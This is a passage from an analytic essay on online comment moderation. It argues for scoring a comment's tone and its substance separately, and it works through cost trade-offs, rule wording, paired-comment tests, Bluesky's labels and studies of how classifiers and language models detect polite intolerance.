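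Srinivasan does not think all anger is apt. In a later interview with the same title (Srinivasan and Law, 2025), she says that some of Donald Trump's voters are angry about losing a racially homogeneous America to which nobody is entitled, while others have real economic grievances but blame migrants and minorities. Many of those voters would reject this account of their anger. In *Haters gonna hate*, a Crooked Timber blog post responding to her original paper, Bertram (2019) observes that judging whether anger is apt requires an independent theory of morality. The person who wrote the rude attack on migrants presumably thinks his anger is apt too. A moderator who spared only apt anger would have to decide who had wronged whom, so Srinivasan's argument is more useful as a reason to tolerate anger in general than as a test for individual comments.

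### Who decides what is intolerant?

Substance rules often require moral rulings. For example, a rule against denying a group its rights is difficult to apply to a thread on abortion. One side believes that abortion denies unborn children the right to life, and the other believes that a ban denies women control of their own bodies. Each can sincerely describe the other's position as intolerant, so a moderator who removes either one takes a side. The same problem arises with religious exemptions from discrimination law and with transgender athletes in women's sport.

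Researchers' own definitions can cover a lot of ordinary politics. Papacharissi's coders looked for labels as mild as "liberal", and they counted a rant about petrol prices because its author called the others "SUV driving spoiled rotten consumers". Oh and Downey want platforms to develop moderation with anti-racist, feminist and other critical theorists, and an opponent of abortion could reasonably expect the resulting rules to disfavor their views. Libby Hemphill, who studies white supremacist language, argued in a VentureBeat opinion piece that platforms should care less about politeness. She advised that detection systems look for subjects that white supremacists often discuss instead of specific terms. Her list of those subjects included pro-Trump messaging, although tens of millions of Americans who are not white supremacists have voted for Trump.

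Rules against false claims give moderators a similar power and carry the risk of mistaken consensus that worried Alexander. The danger is greater with larger operators. A large social network applies its definitions to hundreds of millions of people, and its owners could change them after an election or under government pressure. With a language-model moderator, they would only need to edit a few sentences, and the model might add its own political leanings. Franks, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes the view that exclusion by large private platforms can harm democratic deliberation at least as much as exclusion by governments.

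Users may not even learn that a company has moderated their content. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, cites an investigation that found Instagram had demoted nongraphic images of war and hidden comments without telling the people who wrote them. Instagram had also removed some comments as spam, including ones about Israel and Palestine, and did not let the writers appeal. Its owner, Meta, openly says that it reduces the spread of some "problematic content" that breaks none of its policies.

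Evidence that platforms enforce their rules evenly would only partly answer these worries. Tech Policy Press' *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform Censorship* concludes that when platforms moderate conservative content more than other content, they do so because it breaks their rules more often. A conservative could reply that people with different politics wrote those rules. The review also concludes that when platforms restrict people for speech that breaks no rule, the burden falls overwhelmingly on marginalised communities. The people a rule against intolerance should protect therefore also have reason to distrust a powerful moderator.

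### Contested tone, published definitions and appeals

One reply is that tone rules also involve contested judgments, because a moderator must decide whose idea of courtesy to enforce. When Stryker, Conway and Danielson asked students what they considered very uncivil, more than 80% included slurs and threats of harm, but fewer than 40% included interruptions or attacks on someone's character. Partisans also tend to see the other party as less civil than their own, even when both behave the same way.

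This reply refutes the claim that a tone rule keeps moderators out of political disputes. The students' answers even suggest that people agree more about slurs and threats, which a substance rule can cover, than about milder discourtesy. But people may agree that speech is offensive without wanting it removed, and Pradel and colleagues found limited public demand for moderating toxic speech. Even if the reply is right, a powerful operator could still abuse either kind of rule.

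Narrow, published definitions limit the moderator's discretion. A site could replace "remove intolerant comments" with a rule such as: "Remove a comment that threatens violence, or that calls for taking an existing legal right from people because of their race, religion, sex or national origin. Support for or opposition to a law on abortion or immigration is not a violation in itself." Without the second sentence, the moderator would have to decide whether the rule covers support for an abortion ban, since a ban can take a legal right from women. Some people will disagree with the site's choice, but they can read the rule, argue with it and check decisions against it. They can also submit matched comments from opposing political sides and see whether the moderator treats them alike.

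Trained people can apply such definitions consistently. Papacharissi's two coders scored about 0.9 on a 0-to-1 index of agreement, both for threats to democracy and for threats to individual rights. Their agreement is evidence that her questions were clear, but it doesn't show that her definitions were fair.

A narrow definition lets some intolerance through. Hemphill gives "we should protect white children" as an example of the sentiments her team detected in white supremacist speech. The sentence contains no threat and no call to take away anyone's rights. To catch it, a moderator would have to judge what the writer meant, and a rule that permits such judgments restores much of the discretion that the narrow definition removed. Anyone writing a substance rule has to decide how much polite intolerance to accept to keep decisions predictable.

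Appeals help correct wrong decisions in particular cases. They work only if the site tells people that it has acted and which rule it applied, so they don't help against hidden downranking. An appeal to the company that wrote a rule is also unlikely to correct a bias in the rule. For that, users need an outside reviewer or a choice of sites with different standards. Civil Comments, a commenting system that has since closed, let each site define civility for itself and asked people to rate other comments before posting their own. Each site could set its own rules on substance in the same way, which would limit the reach of any one operator, although a local majority can be intolerant too. The owner of a large network can still rewrite a published definition for political reasons, but if the company also publishes every change, users can at least see what it did and when.

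## The case for scoring tone and substance separately

A site can score a comment's tone and substance separately and respond differently to each score. Rewording can usually fix a rude comment but not a harmful proposal, so the site can reserve removal for harmful substance and use gentler measures against rudeness.

### A response for each kind of comment

| | Acceptable substance | Harmful substance |
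|---|---|---|
| Civil tone | Leave it up | Have a person review it for removal |
| Rude tone | Leave it up, but offer the writer a rewording or let readers filter it out | Remove it |

In the measles thread, the site would leave the polite question alone. It would keep the angry correction, show its author a calmer version and let readers who dislike profanity hide it. A person would review the polite false claim, and the software would remove the rude attack immediately.

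A site that uses a single score can make a policy choice without noticing it. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) studied the Hateful Memes dataset, a standard test for AI moderators that classes each meme as hateful or not. Three annotators relabeled 2,030 of the memes, recording incivility and intolerance separately. The old "hateful" label matched the new intolerance label on 89% of the memes and the incivility label on 80%, so it mainly captured substance. But it captured some kinds of intolerance much better than others. More than 90% of the memes that attacked people over race, religion or gender had the "hateful" label, compared with 35% of those that treated political opponents as illegitimate or called for their elimination. Anyone who trained a moderator on the old label would have made it too lenient on political intolerance, probably without intending to. Herrmann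 and colleagues call the choice of what to moderate a "governance decision" that platforms may reasonably make in different ways.

The evidence that separate labels make software more accurate is mixed. In the main results, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained about five percentage points on each of three tasks when it was trained on the old and new labels together. But in the appendix, which reports averages over five training runs, joint training was less accurate than training on the new labels alone, at 77% versus 81% for incivility and 69% versus 76% for intolerance. The better argument for two scores is that a site using them has to state what it is trying to remove.

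A reviewer can also do more than keep or delete a comment. Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025), in *PerspectiveMod*, asked five experienced moderators and a larger group of crowd workers whether each of 225 comments needed moderation and, if so, what kind. The options included policing, correcting a claim, improving a comment and keeping the discussion on topic. A reviewer could leave the courteous but false comment up with a correction attached, so parents who had heard the claim elsewhere would see the answer.

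However, human review is not a reliable check on software, and reviewers need a written rule as much as software does. The five experts barely agreed on which comments needed moderation, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.055 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their question was very broad, since it covered helping a writer as well as punishing one. Papacharissi's two coders, who applied specific definitions of intolerance, agreed far more often.

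### What each mistake costs

Whether a two-score rule is worth the trouble depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *a* be the cost of wrongly removing an acceptable comment and *b* the cost of missing a violation. Then:

expected cost = *a* × false positives + *b* × false negatives

Suppose that a forum receives 1,000 comments in a day, divided as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Acceptable | Harmful |
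|---|---|---|
| Civil | 700 | 30 |
| Rude | 150 | 120 |

A rule that detects tone perfectly removes all 270 rude comments and nothing else. But 150 of those comments are acceptable, and 30 harmful comments stay up, so the rule's total loss is 150*a* + 30*b*.

Now suppose the forum uses an imperfect substance rule with a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 5%. It misses 30% of the 150 harmful comments, which is 45, and wrongly removes 5% of the 850 acceptable ones, which is 42.5 on an average day. Its cost is 42.5*a* + 45*b*. This is lower than the tone rule's cost when 15*b* is less than 107.5*a*, which means *b* is less than about 7.2 times *a*.

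| Rule | Wrongful removals | Missed violations | Cost if *b* = *a* | Cost if *b* = 5*a* | Cost if *b* = 10*a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove nothing | 0 | 150 | 150*a* | 750*a* | 1,500*a* |
| Perfect tone rule | 150 | 30 | 180*a* | 300*a* | 450*a* |
| Imperfect substance rule | 42.5 | 45 | 87.5*a* | 267.5*a* | 492.5*a* |

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the perfect tone rule is worse than no moderation at all. It does better when missed violations are very harmful, because 80% of the violations on this forum are rude and the tone rule catches them all, while the substance rule catches only 70% of violations. If the substance rule also caught 80%, it would outperform the tone rule at any ratio of *b* to *a*. The same would be true if 60 of the 150 harmful comments were civil instead of 30. These proportions differ from site to site, so a site should label a sample of its comments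 and count the four groups before it chooses a rule.

The ratio of *b* to *a* depends on what the site values, so no measurement can settle it. The ratio also varies with the violation. A site might consider a missed death threat a hundred times worse than a wrongful removal, and a missed stereotype only slightly worse. It can therefore give each type of violation its own *b*. The social network Bluesky does something similar when it punishes users. Its strike system assigns each policy one of four severity levels, with warnings or short suspensions for lesser violations and permanent removal for critical ones (Bluesky, 2026).

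A defender of tone rules could object that the example is unfair, because it calls 150 rude comments "acceptable" and so assumes that leaving them up does no harm. If rudeness drives people away, each of those comments does some harm, *r*, when left up. The substance rule leaves up 142.5 of them, so its total harm becomes 42.5*a* + 45*b* + 142.5*r*. Even when *b* equals *a*, the tone rule does less harm if *r* is more than about 0.65*a*. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about the size of *r*. Offering to reword comments and letting readers set filters are ways to try to reduce *r* without removing anyone's comment.

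The threshold for removal also depends on the harm of wrongly removing a comment, *a*, and the harm of wrongly leaving one up, *b*. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats moderation as estimating the probability *p* that content violates a given policy. Removing a comment has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*a*, and leaving it up has an expected harm of *pb*, so removal does less expected harm when *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*).

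If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. According to *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), this is the cut-off for ShieldGemma, a Google model that reads a written policy and returns a probability of violation. The Coral Project's default of 0.8 would suit a site that considers a wrongful removal four times as bad as a missed violation. Both examples assume that the scores are accurate probabilities for the site's own comments, but toxicity scores often are not.

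Tone needs a separate threshold from substance. An unnecessary offer to reword a post wastes only a few seconds of the writer's time, so a site can make the offer even when the evidence of rudeness is weak. Software may also make different mistakes when judging tone and substance. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on Bluesky posts. On posts where the human judges were unanimous, the models caught at least 95% of the rude ones but wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of the others. When checking for intolerance or threats, they wrongly flagged almost no posts, but most of them missed considerably more violations than they had for rudeness.

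The invented forum also shows why a person should review flagged civil comments before removal. If the substance rule is equally accurate on civil and rude comments, it flags 84 harmful and 7.5 acceptable comments among the rude ones, so 92% of those flags are correct. Among the civil ones, it flags 21 harmful and 35 acceptable comments, so only 38% of those flags are correct. The difference arises because a much smaller share of civil comments are harmful.

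If a reviewer correctly judged all 56 civil comments that the software flagged, wrongful removals would fall from 42.5 to 7.5 a day, and missed violations would stay at 45. The forum would save 35*a*, so the reviews would be worthwhile if each cost less than about 0.6*a*. A site that cares much more about missed violations than wrongful removals might skip the reviews and remove everything the software flags. A site without staff might have to do the same or leave the flagged civil comments up.

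### Writing the rule

A language-model moderator needs written questions about both tone and substance. Herrmann and colleagues put both questions in one prompt and asked for two answers. They cite Kern and colleagues, who found that human annotators agreed most when they judged tone and content at the same time.

Very short definitions leave too much open. Bluesky's moderators label a post "rude" if it is "Rude or impolite, including crude language and disrespectful comments, without constructive purpose". The last three words add intention to a definition of tone, so two moderators could agree that the angry correction is crude and still disagree about the label. The definition of "intolerant" is "Discrimination against protected groups", which specifies the targets but gives little idea of which acts count.

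Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found that more detailed rules helped models moderate posts. They gave several models different amounts of Bluesky's policy and compared the models' decisions with human judgments. Models given only the label definitions flagged far more posts than people did. Adding each label's scope and exceptions roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%. Some of the added detail came from rules for classifying images, so the benefit may differ for text alone.

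One post in the study was an obscene remark about Christ. Google's Gemma 4 labeled it intolerant because it seemed to target Christians, while another model, Qwen3.5, labeled it merely rude. Two of the researchers then reviewed the disagreement and didn't fully agree either. A one-sentence rule on whether mocking a religious figure counts as attacking believers would have given the models and the researchers a standard to apply.

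A rule for the measles thread could read:

Tone and substance can be scored with two separate questions. The tone question is whether the comment insults another participant or swears at them, regardless of whether its claims are true. The substance question is whether the comment, however polite its wording, does any of three things: threatens a person or group with violence or encourages others to attack them; calls for taking an existing legal right from people because of their race, religion, sex or national origin; or presents as fact a medical claim that contradicts the attached guidance from the health authority and could lead a parent to endanger a child. The answer to the substance question is "no" if the writer quotes such a statement to report, criticise or ask about it. Supporting or opposing a law on abortion or immigration is not a violation in itself.

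Each part of the substance question names an act and a target, so the moderator doesn't have to decide whether a comment is "harmful" in general. The medical clause refers to a particular document, which users can check if they disagree with a decision and the site can update if the authority changes its advice. The authority could still be wrong, but everyone can see whose judgment the site relies on.

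The exception for quotation preserves the distinction between using offensive words and mentioning them. Without it, a reader who copied the rude attack to condemn it could have the comment removed. In 2025, Bluesky added a section on protected expression to its guidelines, covering journalism, education, advocacy and mental health, after users worried about how the rules would affect marginalised people and creative work. People can abuse such an exception by posting a slur in quotation marks and adding "just reporting". The rule above therefore exempts quotations based on their purpose, which a moderator has to judge from the surrounding sentences.

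*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) explains that large platforms usually write policies for frontline reviewers as black-and-white codes that leave little room for personal judgment. Such codes tend to grow as their writers add edge cases, and it isn't clear that models use all of the additions. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the rules that supported their decisions, Gemma 4 never cited about half of the policy's 177 rules. A model's citations may not reveal what influenced it, but a site can delete a clause and test whether any decisions change.

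Good faith needs a separate rule based on conduct. The site could flag an account for human review if its owner repeatedly attributes to others things they did not write, or keeps posting a claim without addressing a specific objection already raised. This would catch the supplement seller but not the frightened parent.

The second test should only require a person to respond to the objection. It must not depend on who won the argument, because someone with an unpopular but correct opinion may be told many times that others have "answered" it. A moderator with access to the earlier comments can check for a response without deciding who is right.

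A definition based on conduct can still favour one side. Shadowbanner (2025), an independent service that labels Bluesky posts, applies the label "Debate Lord" to people who argue in bad faith. Its examples include moving the goalposts and sea-lioning, which means wearing someone down with endless polite requests for answers. People of any politics can do either, but the list also includes "Red Scare/anti-socialist cudgels", which only opponents of socialism are likely to use.

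### Testing with paired comments

A site can check whether its moderator keeps tone and substance apart by writing pairs of comments that differ in only one of them.

| What changes | First comment | Second comment | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | "The vaccine does not cause autism, you moron." | "The vaccine does not cause autism." | Only the tone answer changes |
| Substance | "May I gently suggest that this vaccine causes autism?" | "May I gently suggest that this vaccine does not cause autism?" | Only the substance answer changes |
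| Use and mention | "Throw migrant children out of our schools." | "A councillor said, 'Throw migrant children out of our schools.' He should apologise." | The substance answer changes from "yes" to "no" |

The tester counts how often each answer changes. On pairs that differ only in tone, the substance answer should never change. But a moderator that answered "no" to everything would also pass that test, so the tester needs the other pairs too. A moderator that has only learned to flag the word "autism" would do well on the first row but fail the second, because it would give both comments the same answer.

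The Hateful Memes dataset uses a similar method. It includes "benign confounders" so that a program can't identify a hateful meme from its picture or words alone. The same sentence may be harmless over one picture and hateful over another.

People should check the pairs before the moderator sees them, because a rewrite can change more than its author intended. Srinivasan's argument about anger suggests that a polite version of a complaint may lose part of the accusation. If human readers think the substance has changed, the pair belongs in a different test. The site also needs many pairs, because a moderator that makes no mistakes on 100 of them could still have a true error rate as high as about 3%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

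Another useful test is to keep the comment fixed and change the rule. If the new rule allows profanity, the moderator should stop flagging it. Chakrabarti and colleagues used this idea to train CoPE, a small model for applying written policies, on the same content under policies that contradicted one another. They wanted it to apply the policy it was given instead of memorising a general idea of bad content. They also cite Palla and colleagues, who found that small differences in a prompt's phrasing can change a model's decisions. A site should therefore try several wordings of its rule that mean the same thing. If the decisions vary a lot, some of them depend on the wording of the rule rather than its meaning.

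Testers should write some of the pairs about groups and parties they dislike. They can easily write a convincing polite version of their own opinions and a clumsy one of an opponent's, which would make the moderator look fairer or more biased than it is.

### Letting readers set the filter

A rival view is that a site should label comments and let readers decide what to see. One person may enjoy a heated argument that another finds unbearable, and neither has to impose a preference on the other. A mistaken label also does less damage than a mistaken removal, since anyone who wants to can still read the comment.

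Bluesky has built much of its moderation around this idea. Its *Composable Moderation*, published in 2023, proposed removing illegal material, labeling other objectionable posts and letting users choose whether to hide them, show them or put a warning over them. Users can also subscribe to labels from independent services. One of these, Blacksky, aims to reduce the harm that Black users experience on the network.

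Bluesky labels rudeness, intolerance and threats separately, so a user can choose to see crude arguments but hide attacks on protected groups. Its moderators apply all three labels by hand. In 2025 they labelled about 295,000 posts and accounts "rude" and about 60,000 "intolerant". Bluesky removed only about 32,000 items under its policy on respectful discourse, roughly one for every nine "rude" labels. The company says this approach lets users decide how to handle impoliteness while it removes serious harassment and threats.

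Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) report in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* that Bluesky hides "rude" posts by default but only puts a warning over "intolerant" ones. Readers who never change their settings therefore get an app that treats bad manners more severely than discrimination. Users can reverse this, but they can't completely opt out of Bluesky's moderation in its official app, according to a guide by the digital rights group EFF. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (2024) adds that users who want independent labels must find the services that provide them and work out which ones to trust.

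Filters also depend on the quality of the labels. Singh and colleagues checked a sample of labelled posts and judged that only 51% of those marked "rude" and 67% of those marked "intolerant" broke Bluesky's policies, compared with 89% of those marked "threat". They suggest that their annotators lacked context, because most of these posts were replies and the annotators saw them without the conversations. But missing context can't be the whole explanation, because for intolerance and threats, the annotators agreed with Bluesky slightly more often on replies than on standalone posts.

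The labels often come too late to help. Among labelled posts, the median delay was 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant", by which time most likely readers had probably seen the post. Many posts that warrant a label never get one. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, the annotators found 17 that called for one of the labels that Bluesky's moderators apply by hand, and none of the 17 had one. The sample is small, but the result is unsurprising because moderators mostly look at posts that users report. Faster software could reduce the delay and find more violations, but it would also mislabel more posts.

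Better labels would not solve the main problem, that a filter protects the reader who sets it and not the person a comment targets. Suppose someone posts a nurse's work address and courteously invites readers to tell her in person what they think of her. She can hide the post, but the people who might turn up at the hospital can still read it, and by hiding it she may lose her only warning. Bluesky accepts this limit and keeps baseline rules against violence, exploitation and fraud that users can't switch off.

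False medical claims can also hurt people who never read them. A mother can filter out polite but false claims about measles, but her baby, who is too young for the vaccine, can still catch the disease from a child whose parents believed those claims and didn't vaccinate.

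## How often hostility is polite, and whether classifiers catch it

In the invented forum, 80% of the harmful comments were rude, so a perfect tone rule caught most of them. Researchers who judged the tone and substance of real posts separately have found that the share of harmful posts that were rude ranged from less than 20% to more than 80%. The lower the share, the less useful tone is for identifying harmful posts.

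### What a perfect tone rule would catch

In *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility*, Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier on hand-labelled posts and ran it on 2.6 million political tweets by about 230,000 American users. The classifier labelled each tweet separately for impolite style and intolerant substance. The table compares the results with the labels Herrmann and colleagues gave their memes by hand.

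| | Political tweets | Memes |
|---|---|---|
| Civil and tolerant | 71.6% | 50% |
| Civil but intolerant | 10.8% | 6% |
| Uncivil but tolerant | 15.1% | 13% |
| Uncivil and intolerant | 2.5% | 31% |

Suppose a moderator judges only tone, and flags every uncivil post and no civil ones. Of all tweets, 10.8% are intolerant but civil, 15.1% are uncivil but not intolerant, and 2.5% are both intolerant and uncivil. The moderator would therefore catch 19% of the intolerant tweets (2.5/13.3), and 14% of the tweets it flagged would be intolerant (2.5/17.6). Among the memes, it would catch 84% of the intolerant ones (31/37), and 70% of those it flagged would be intolerant (31/44).

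Compared with flagging at random, rudeness was almost no help in identifying intolerant tweets, but it was useful for memes. Flagging 17.6% of the tweets at random would catch 17.6% of the intolerant ones, with a precision of 13.3%. Flagging 44% of the memes at random would catch 44% of the intolerant ones, with a precision of 37%.

The older studies fall in between. A rule that detected rude tone perfectly would have caught at most half of the intolerant messages in Papacharissi's newsgroups and slightly more than half of the intolerant comments in Rossini's Brazilian data.

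### Why the tweets and memes differ

Part of the gap comes from the choice of memes. The Hateful Memes dataset was designed as a difficult test for software, and more than a third of it is hateful. Herrmann and colleagues' sample matched this collection, and they warn that incivility and intolerance may occur at different rates on real platforms. Most of the intolerance they found concerned race, religion or gender, and vulgarity was by far the most common kind of incivility. Their definition of incivility also includes disrespect, so a crude joke that degrades a religion easily counts as both uncivil and intolerant.

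The figures for tweets have a different weakness. A classifier produced the labels, and it made many mistakes, especially about intolerance. Random mistakes in two labels make them look less related than they are. But such mistakes can't fully explain the small overlap, because people's labels overlap even less. In the 13,100 tweets that crowd workers judged, 24.6% were only impolite, 15.1% were only intolerant and 2.6% were both. A rule that flagged every impolite tweet and no others would catch 15% of the intolerant tweets with a precision of 10%, which is lower than the precision of flagging at random.

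The researchers' methods may have exaggerated this separation. They used Perspective to find some of the rude tweets and later trained a classifier to find more intolerant ones, so the two kinds partly entered the sample by different routes. Workers also had to choose one of four answers (impolite, intolerant, both or neither), and the researchers discarded any tweet for which no answer won a majority. If two workers chose "both", two chose "impolite" and one chose "intolerant", they discarded the tweet, even though four of the five workers considered it impolite and three considered it intolerant.

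The definition of intolerance probably matters more than any of this. Pendzel and colleagues defined it as speech that excludes or silences a social or political group or denies its rights. Most of what the workers found was hostility between political parties. One of their training examples called Democrats enemies of the country, which comes close to denying that they have a legitimate place in politics. Other labels are harder to defend. The workers labelled one tweet intolerant for telling Republicans that they "don't even know how to keep the electricity on", and another for saying that "the lefties are lying" about the economy, though many people would call both tweets ordinary criticism.

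People can make complaints like these without swearing, so counting them as intolerant makes intolerance look more polite. The 19% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often racism is rude. Only 1.8% of the sampled tweets mentioned immigration.

However, intolerance can also be mostly civil under a narrower definition. Rivlin-Angert and Mor-Lan (2025), in *The Enemy from Within*, looked for Hebrew sentences that attack the legitimacy of a political opponent, for example by calling the opponent a traitor. They excluded criticism of policy, however harsh, such as a sentence that called a budget negligent and a danger to the economy and society. They examined the tone of 642 delegitimising sentences from Facebook posts and news media, and only a quarter contained mockery, swearing or insults. The Facebook posts came from parties and politicians, who have reasons to watch their language, so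 anonymous commenters would probably be ruder. One researcher labelled the tone of every sentence, so there is no measure of whether others would agree.

Rossini's figure of about half is probably the best guide for a newspaper's comment section, because it is based on hand-labelled comments on real news stories, though all from one Brazilian portal.

### Perspective and GPT-4 on political tweets

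A perfect tone rule is hypothetical, but Pendzel and colleagues also tested how well real software detected impoliteness and intolerance. They started with 885,000 tweets by people who followed at least two highly partisan or unreliable accounts, balanced between left and right. A classifier picked out about 82,000 political tweets, and the researchers chose which of these to label.

The researchers hired 125 crowd workers in the United States, gave them a codebook and tested them on six tweets before they could start. Three to five workers judged each tweet, and control questions were mixed in to catch careless work. The workers agreed with each other somewhat less about intolerance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.54) than about impoliteness (0.63). A scholar of political communication then labelled 300 of the tweets and agreed with the workers' majority slightly more about intolerance (0.61) than about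 impoliteness (0.57).

The gap was larger for software. Perspective, with a threshold of 0.5, did much worse on intolerance. The researchers gave OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a definition and three examples. They also fine-tuned, or further trained, several smaller language models on the labelled tweets.

| System | F1 for impoliteness | F1 for intolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.56 | 0.19 |
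| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Best fine-tuned model | 0.70 | 0.59 |

Perspective caught 18% of the intolerant tweets, and 20% of the tweets it flagged were intolerant. Both figures are close to what a perfect tone rule would achieve on the larger collection, as one would expect from a score that mainly measures tone. A different threshold would not have helped much. Given one intolerant tweet and one other tweet picked at random, Perspective would score the intolerant one higher only 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For impoliteness, the figure was 84%.

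These results are dated. The researchers collected the tweets for labelling in December 2021, Perspective is about to close, and OpenAI replaced GPT-4 long ago. Still, all eight systems they tested did better on impoliteness than on intolerance, and the reasons may apply to newer systems too.

The classifier mistook 44% of the intolerant tweets for neutral ones, compared with 27% of the impolite tweets. One reason for the difference is vocabulary. The researchers estimated how much individual words contributed to the classifier's decisions. The words that pointed to impoliteness were mostly swear words and insults such as "stupid", which are rude in almost any sentence. The words that pointed to intolerance included "republicans", "democrats", "liberal" and "party", which appear in all kinds of political discussion, so a model has to work out what the writer is saying about the group to recognise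 intolerance.

Another reason is that older training data contained little intolerance. When the researchers trained a model on three earlier incivility datasets instead of their own, its recall on their tweets fell by 23%, mainly because it missed intolerant ones. A newspaper that adopts a classifier trained on rude comments could have the same problem, even if the classifier scored well in its developer's tests.

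Looking at accounts as well as tweets might help. About 7% of users wrote half of the uncivil tweets (impolite, intolerant or both), and 44% wrote none. People who tweeted about politics more often wrote a larger share of intolerant tweets. In the researchers' early experiments, predictions improved when the model used information about a user's social network. But a moderator that used such information could treat the same sentence differently depending on whom its author follows, which would be hard to justify to the author.

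### White supremacist posts without swearing

Worries about polite extremism often concern white supremacists, whose posts were probably rare in a collection dominated by party politics. Hemphill studied such posts directly in *Very Fine People*, a report for the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. Her team collected about 275,000 posts from Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, and 756,000 tweets from accounts linked to the "alt-right". They compared these with 510,000 comments from popular Reddit discussions.

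Swearing was common on Reddit but rare on Stormfront, and only a few Stormfront posts contained strong ethnic slurs. The writers instead talked constantly about race, often alongside conspiracy theories about Jews or the supposed decline of white people. Their language was similar on Stormfront and Twitter, so they don't seem to have cleaned it up only for a mainstream audience. Hemphill thinks this restraint is partly strategic, because white nationalists have openly discussed trying to appear respectable. When people criticise them, they claim to be civil and complain about their critics' tone.

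Hemphill's data are strong evidence against relying on lists of banned words, but weaker evidence about classifiers such as Perspective, because a post without profanity can still be rude. For example, one Stormfront user compared Jews to the goblins in a video game. The sentence contains no swear words, but many readers would call it disrespectful, so a classifier trained on readers' reactions might give it a high toxicity score. Still, Hemphill argues that Perspective flags too much profanity and misses polite white supremacist speech, which is plausible given Perspective's poor results on intolerant tweets.

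Some of the difference in swearing may come from the subject or from each site's customs, since Reddit users were often chatting about games and films. The researchers also could not see posts that Twitter had already deleted. If Twitter had removed the profane ones, the remaining posts would be more polite than the full set. Hemphill considers this unlikely, but it would support her main complaint, because the polite posts would have survived moderation.

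Her team also trained a simple classifier to tell Stormfront posts from Reddit comments. It weighted each word or two-word phrase by how strongly it indicated one site, and it was right 91% of the time. The strongest indicator of Stormfront was "anti-white". This shows that extremist posts can be easy to recognise even when they contain no swearing, but the task was easier than real moderation because the classifier could succeed partly by telling politics from entertainment. It would be harder to separate white supremacists from ordinary conservatives arguing about immigration. The team also compared the extremists' vocabulary with that of conservative politicians and found clear differences, but politicians choose their public words more carefully than most commenters.

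*A Weakly Supervised Classifier and Dataset of White Supremacist Language* (2023) describes classifiers trained to tell ideological posts on white supremacist sites from posts in similar online spaces not known for white supremacy. These classifiers outperformed earlier ones on three hand-labelled datasets. The researchers also added anti-racist texts as counterexamples, because hate speech classifiers often learn to treat any mention of a marginalised group as hateful.

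Even a very accurate classifier of this kind would identify an ideology rather than a rule violation. Hemphill wrote in VentureBeat that white supremacists were just as likely to use their distinctive language to recruit people and build solidarity as to attack anyone. A site that bans only threats and calls to remove people's rights would therefore have to check each flagged post for these. To remove the other flagged posts too, it would need a broader rule, with the problems of discretion that brings.

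### Hostility that readers have to infer

Computer scientists have studied implicit hate much more than polite hate. Hate speech is implicit when readers have to infer the hostility, for example from irony, a stereotype or a coded term. The two often overlap, but a courteous suggestion that schools turn away migrant children is polite and explicit, and a sarcastic insult can be rude and implicit.

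Implicit hate has been difficult for software to detect. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews results on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements that are subtly hateful towards particular groups. Standard toxicity classifiers did worse on these statements than on explicit hate. The review also reports that GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, often misunderstood hateful metaphors.

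Sometimes the software lacks knowledge that human readers take for granted. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) includes a Chinese comment that praises someone's skilful movements but calls the person a cotton picker. Readers who know the history of American slavery can recognise the racism, but the words alone resemble a compliment. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 did best in English and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 did best in Chinese, so a site should test models in the language its users write. The models still made some errors on comments that depended on context.

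*Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes one way to supply the missing knowledge. A language model writes background information about a post, and the classifier receives both. The researchers tested this on Latent Hatred, a collection of implicitly hateful tweets sorted into types such as incitement and stereotyping. For a newspaper, the obvious background would include the article and the earlier comments, which the site already has.

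Kermani, Oudlajani and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Old wine in old glasses* that most users express hostility openly, so implicit messages may be less of a problem than others have suggested. They studied 47,278 popular Persian tweets from the protests that followed Mahsa Amini's death in Iran in 2022. Their coders classed 31.5% of the tweets as hostile. Only 1% of all tweets were highly implicit in their hostility, or about one in thirty of the hostile ones.

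But open hostility isn't always rude. Nearly half of the hostile tweets were classed as "pejorative speech", which by definition contained no profanity. A tone rule against swearing would have missed them, although a broader one might have caught some. The tweets also had at least 1,000 likes a day, and people may avoid subtle hints when writing for a large audience.

Kermani and colleagues then asked seven OpenAI models to sort tweets into insults, threats, pejorative speech and neutral messages. The best model's F1, averaged across the categories, was 0.57. A much smaller model fine-tuned on Persian tweets scored 0.69, which rose to 0.78 after the researchers added more examples of threats. Some of this gap reflects disagreement about what counts as hostile. One tweet said that the Iranian regime had trapped students in a university car park and wanted to slaughter them. The coders called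 it pejorative, and GPT-4.5 called it neutral. Anyone who thinks people should be free to accuse a government of violence may prefer the model's answer.

### Newer language models

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 used more capable models than GPT-4. In the Bluesky study by Chou and colleagues, most of the seven models still missed more intolerance and threats than rudeness. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight publicly downloadable models on 11,315 tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets antisemitic.

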